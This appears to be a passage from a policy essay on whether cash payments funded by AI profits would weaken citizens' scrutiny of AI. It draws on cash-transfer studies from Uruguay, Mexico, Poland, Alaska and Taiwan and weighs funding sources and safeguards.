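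A displaced worker in a rich country is in a different position from someone in Kananga, where most people had never met a tax collector. ICTD, a research center on taxation, notes that the Kananga experiment captured a one-time change and cannot show what further tax collection would do, and that three-quarters of the people at the town halls were men. Someone who has paid income tax for twenty years would probably not quickly forget that public money comes from people like them. But they would lose the ability to bargain by withholding tax, and young people who never held a job might never have it.

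Alaska is a rough test of politics without a personal income tax, which it abolished in 1980 after oil money started coming in. Alaskans vote more when their dividend is larger, but that is weak evidence of how closely they watch the rest of the budget.

A government could also use payments to make people feel that public money is theirs. In 2006 Martin Sandbu proposed that resource-rich states credit each citizen with an equal share of the revenue and then openly tax part of it back to fund public services, so that everyone could see how much there was and how much the government took. A government that taxed AI companies could do the same by paying $1,500 a month and visibly taxing back $500, instead of paying $1,000 and keeping the rest out of sight. Paler's results give some reason to expect people to watch that $500 more closely, although nobody has tried this with a guaranteed income.

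### Rewarding whoever pays

Cash programs let researchers test whether voters reward governments for giving them money. In Uruguay, a program called PANES paid poor households whose scores on an eligibility formula met a cutoff. Manacorda, Miguel and Vigorito used that cutoff in *Government Transfers and Political Support* to estimate that recipient households were 11 to 14 percentage points more likely to prefer the current government to the previous one. The effect lasted after the payments ended.

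If a payment to displaced workers had the same effect and reached a tenth of voters, it would raise overall support for the government by 1.1 to 1.4 percentage points. That could decide a close election, even for a government that had handled AI badly. But Manacorda and colleagues show that the lasting effect fits a model in which poorly informed voters use the payments to learn which politicians favor redistribution. People who vote on that basis are judging a government by what it did, though only on redistribution.

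The evidence from Mexico is harder to interpret. Progresa gave poor rural families cash if they met conditions such as keeping their children in school, and the government randomly chose some villages to join early. De La O (2013), in *Do Conditional Cash Transfers Affect Electoral Behavior?*, found that early enrollment substantially raised turnout and the ruling party's vote share in the 2000 presidential election. Opposition parties' shares did not change, so De La O concluded that the program had brought out supporters who would otherwise have stayed at home, rather than winning over opponents.

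Imai, King and Velasco Rivera (2020), in *Do Nonpartisan Programmatic Policies Have Partisan Electoral Effects?*, disputed this. According to slides by Niño-Zarazúa (2018), an earlier version of their work found that De La O's results vanished once they corrected errors in coding and in matching the experiment's villages to election records. *The Electoral Effects of Conditional Cash Transfers* reports that they found no effect on turnout or support for the ruling party, and attributed this to the program's fixed rules, which gave politicians no say over who got the money. Niño-Zarazúa and Filipovich, in *Campaign externalities, programmatic spending, and voting preferences in rural Mexico*, also found no effect in the 2000 and 2012 presidential elections, but a negative one in 2006. The Mexican program is therefore poor evidence that recipients reward whoever pays them.

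In other countries, governments do seem to gain votes from cash transfers. *When populists deliver on their promises* estimates that each $100 per person in transfers from a large new program in Poland raised the ruling party's vote share by nearly two percentage points, and that a third of the extra votes came from new voters. The paper on Mexico's debate also cites Araújo's 2021 review of many studies, which found generally positive electoral effects for governments that introduced conditional cash programs.

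The strongest effects tend to come from programs that voters could link to a particular party. Maricá, the Brazilian town whose local payments preceded higher turnout, shows why that link can be a problem. Kerler and Araujo (2025) argue in *Distributive politics and asymmetric participation* that people who do not know how officials choose recipients may suspect favoritism even when officials follow fixed rules. They find that the rise in voting came from supporters of the mayor's side, which provided the benefit, and that these supporters also did more to display their loyalty. If so, part of the apparent democratic gain from higher turnout may come from people who want the officials in charge to notice them.

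Payments can also divide the public. *Unconditional cash transfer and polarized support* (2026), in the *International Political Science Review*, examines whether cash payments increase political support in established democracies. It attributes the mixed findings of earlier research partly to studies of conditional programs that compare whole districts and so cannot separate recipients from non-recipients. The Polish study has this weakness because it compared municipalities. In Pakistan, where researchers separated the two groups, feeling poorer than others increased political support among recipients of an unconditional payment and reduced it among non-recipients, according to VoxDev's *How relative poverty influences responses to social protection programmes* (2023). A payment only for workers displaced by AI could produce the same split between them and low-paid workers who kept their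 jobs, even though both groups had reasons to question how employers were using AI.

However, recipients of one-off government grants in Uganda became slightly more likely to back the opposition, and recipients in the OpenResearch study felt only slightly warmer toward governors. People grateful for a payment may still object to other things a government does. None of these studies measured whether recipients became less willing to criticize a government over a separate issue such as AI, the effect that would matter most for scrutiny.

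### Defending the payment

A payment gives people a reason to follow politics, but they may follow only the decisions that affect its size. Alaska has the longest record of this. Jay Hammond, the governor who created the state's oil dividend, wanted every resident to have a stake in the oil fund so that they would stop politicians from spending it, and in that respect the dividend worked. In 1999 more than 80% of voters rejected a plan to use some of the fund's earnings for public services.

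The fight intensified after oil prices fell. In 2016 Governor Bill Walker cut the check roughly in half, to $1,022, to help close a budget gap, and the state's supreme court upheld the cut in 2017. Mike Dunleavy won the governorship in 2018 after promising to restore the full amount. In 2019 he vetoed hundreds of millions of dollars of other spending, including a large part of the state's funding for its university, and opponents began a campaign to recall him. James and colleagues found that the effect of bigger checks on turnout is largest in elections for governor, which is consistent with voters focusing on the official who has the most influence over the check.

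Alaskans have watched their state's Permanent Fund closely, and a fund that held AI companies' shares might attract the same attention. But the more time legislators and voters spend on the size of the check, the less they have for other subjects. An AI dividend could turn public debate about AI into a debate about how much money people should get from it.

Taiwan is a case closer to AI, because much of its recent political fight was over how to share the proceeds of a boom in AI chips. The government paid everyone NT$6,000 in 2023. In 2025, with a larger surplus, the ruling Democratic Progressive Party resisted another payment, and Premier Cho Jung-tai and others called such handouts vote-buying. BIEN's *How Taiwan Stumbled Into Basic Income Politics* (2026) recounts how the opposition campaigned for the cash, won every recall vote held that year and secured the payment. BIEN credits the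 promise of cash for those wins, but the recall votes were also about relations with China and the powers of the legislature. By mid-2026 the parties were arguing over whether to make payments automatic, according to BIEN's *Taiwan Is Considering More Universal Cash. It Should Make It Permanent* (2026). AI chips had driven economic growth of 8.68% in 2025, while the median wage was still only about NT$39,000 a month.

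Recipients of an AI dividend could go further and oppose rules that would shrink it. Suppose a public fund pays each person *P* a month, a share *s* of the fund is in AI companies, and a safety rule would lower those companies' value by a fraction *d*. The payment would eventually fall by about

*P* × *s* × *d*.

If a fund invested entirely in AI companies paid each person $1,000 a month, a rule that cut the companies' value by 20% would reduce each payment by $200. Many people who depended on the money would resist a rule like that unless the danger was obvious. If AI companies made up only a tenth of the fund, the loss would be $20.

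Evidence from Alaska cannot show how people would respond to that choice. The state's fund invests in companies and property around the world, and the dividend formula averages several years of earnings, so next year's check hardly depends on next year's drilling. Alaskans may favor oil development for other reasons, such as jobs or the taxes that oil companies pay in place of residents. Every eligible resident also gets the same check, so there is no similar group of Alaskans without it for comparison.

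*Who Benefits*, which studied Denmark and the United States, found that support for cash policies depends at least as much on whether people think their group benefits as on what they gain themselves. Relatives and former coworkers of displaced workers might therefore defend an AI dividend as strongly as the recipients do.

A survey experiment could measure the conflict of interest cheaply. Researchers could describe the same AI safety rule to everyone, tell a random half that it would cut their monthly payment by either $20 or $200, and compare support for the rule. They could then ask participants to write to a legislator about it, because supporting the rule in a survey doesn't actually reduce anyone's payment. If support barely fell at $20 but fell sharply at $200, that would suggest how closely a government could safely tie payments to AI profits.

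### Who should pay

Current proposals differ mainly in where the money would come from, and each source poses its own risks to public scrutiny of AI. Elon Musk favors a government-funded income, which would presumably come from general taxation. Sam Altman, who prefers shared ownership, suggested in 2021 that large companies each year give shares worth 2.5% of their value to a national fund that would pay every adult. The organizers of the AI Dividend pilot are pressing AI companies to contribute directly.

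| Who pays | Who could cut the payment | Main risk for scrutiny | Possible safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| The state, from general taxes | The legislature | Recipients reward the party in power | A fixed formula, payments to everyone |
| A public fund with AI shares | The legislature, or a fall in share prices | Recipients and the state both gain from AI profits | Broad investments, independent managers |
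| AI companies | The companies | Recipients and officials avoid offending the companies | A binding commitment, paid through an independent body |

Funding payments through general taxation ties recipients least closely to AI companies, because a rule that hurt those companies would affect only part of the revenue. But it also gives politicians the most credit for the payments. A fixed formula helps limit that credit, as the null result for Mexico's rule-based program suggests, and paying everyone removes the decision about who counts as displaced by AI. The advantage of general taxation would shrink if AI companies came to supply most of the tax, since the government would then depend on their profits.

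A public fund that makes citizens part owners of AI companies should give them a reason to watch those companies, but mostly for profit. A government with a large stake would also be regulating companies whose share prices affected its voters' payments. Norway reduces this conflict by investing its oil fund only abroad. The United States could not easily do that with a fund meant to share the gains of American AI companies, but it could keep the fund's managers out of regulation and spread most of the money across other industries. People would then receive less of the AI profits, but they would be freer to vote for strict rules.

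Payments from AI companies pose the greatest risk to public scrutiny. Citizens can vote out a government that threatens their income, but they have no vote over a company's board. A republican philosopher such as Philip Pettit would say that recipients depended on a benefactor's goodwill. Mureithi warns that a guaranteed payment could become a convenient way for powerful companies to win public acceptance of AI while a few people kept the ownership and the gains. A company can also abandon a commitment to share its profits. Drago and Laine note that OpenAI's original structure was meant to distribute profits above a limit to the world, and that by April 2025 the company was moving to remove the limit.

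A binding contract would make such promises harder to drop. A company could agree to pay a set share of its revenue for twenty years to an independent body, which would pay recipients without knowing what they had said about the company. Recipients would no longer fear losing their own payments for criticizing the company, but they would still share an interest in its revenue, so a broad mix of contributors would be safer than one large one.

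No formula is completely safe from a legislature. Alaska's constitution protects the capital of the oil fund but not the dividend, which is why Walker's cut could stand. Writing the payment itself into a constitution would protect recipients better, but it would leave the government less room to respond in a crisis. The Taiwanese cabinet objects to automatic payments for this reason. A compromise would let the legislature cut the payment only for everyone at once, in a recorded vote. Officials then could not single out critics, and voters would know who was responsible for a cut.

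None of these designs deals with lost bargaining power, which would come from AI replacing workers rather than from the source of the payments. Drago and Laine want to prevent that loss by favoring AI that assists people over AI that replaces them, spreading control of the technology and strengthening democratic institutions. Kulveit and colleagues think nobody yet has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment. Norway's courts, press and civil service were strong before the oil money arrived, which suggests that timing matters. A government that expects AI to supply much of its revenue would do well to set the payment's rules, fund its auditors and decide who may inspect AI companies while most voters still earn wages and pay tax on them.
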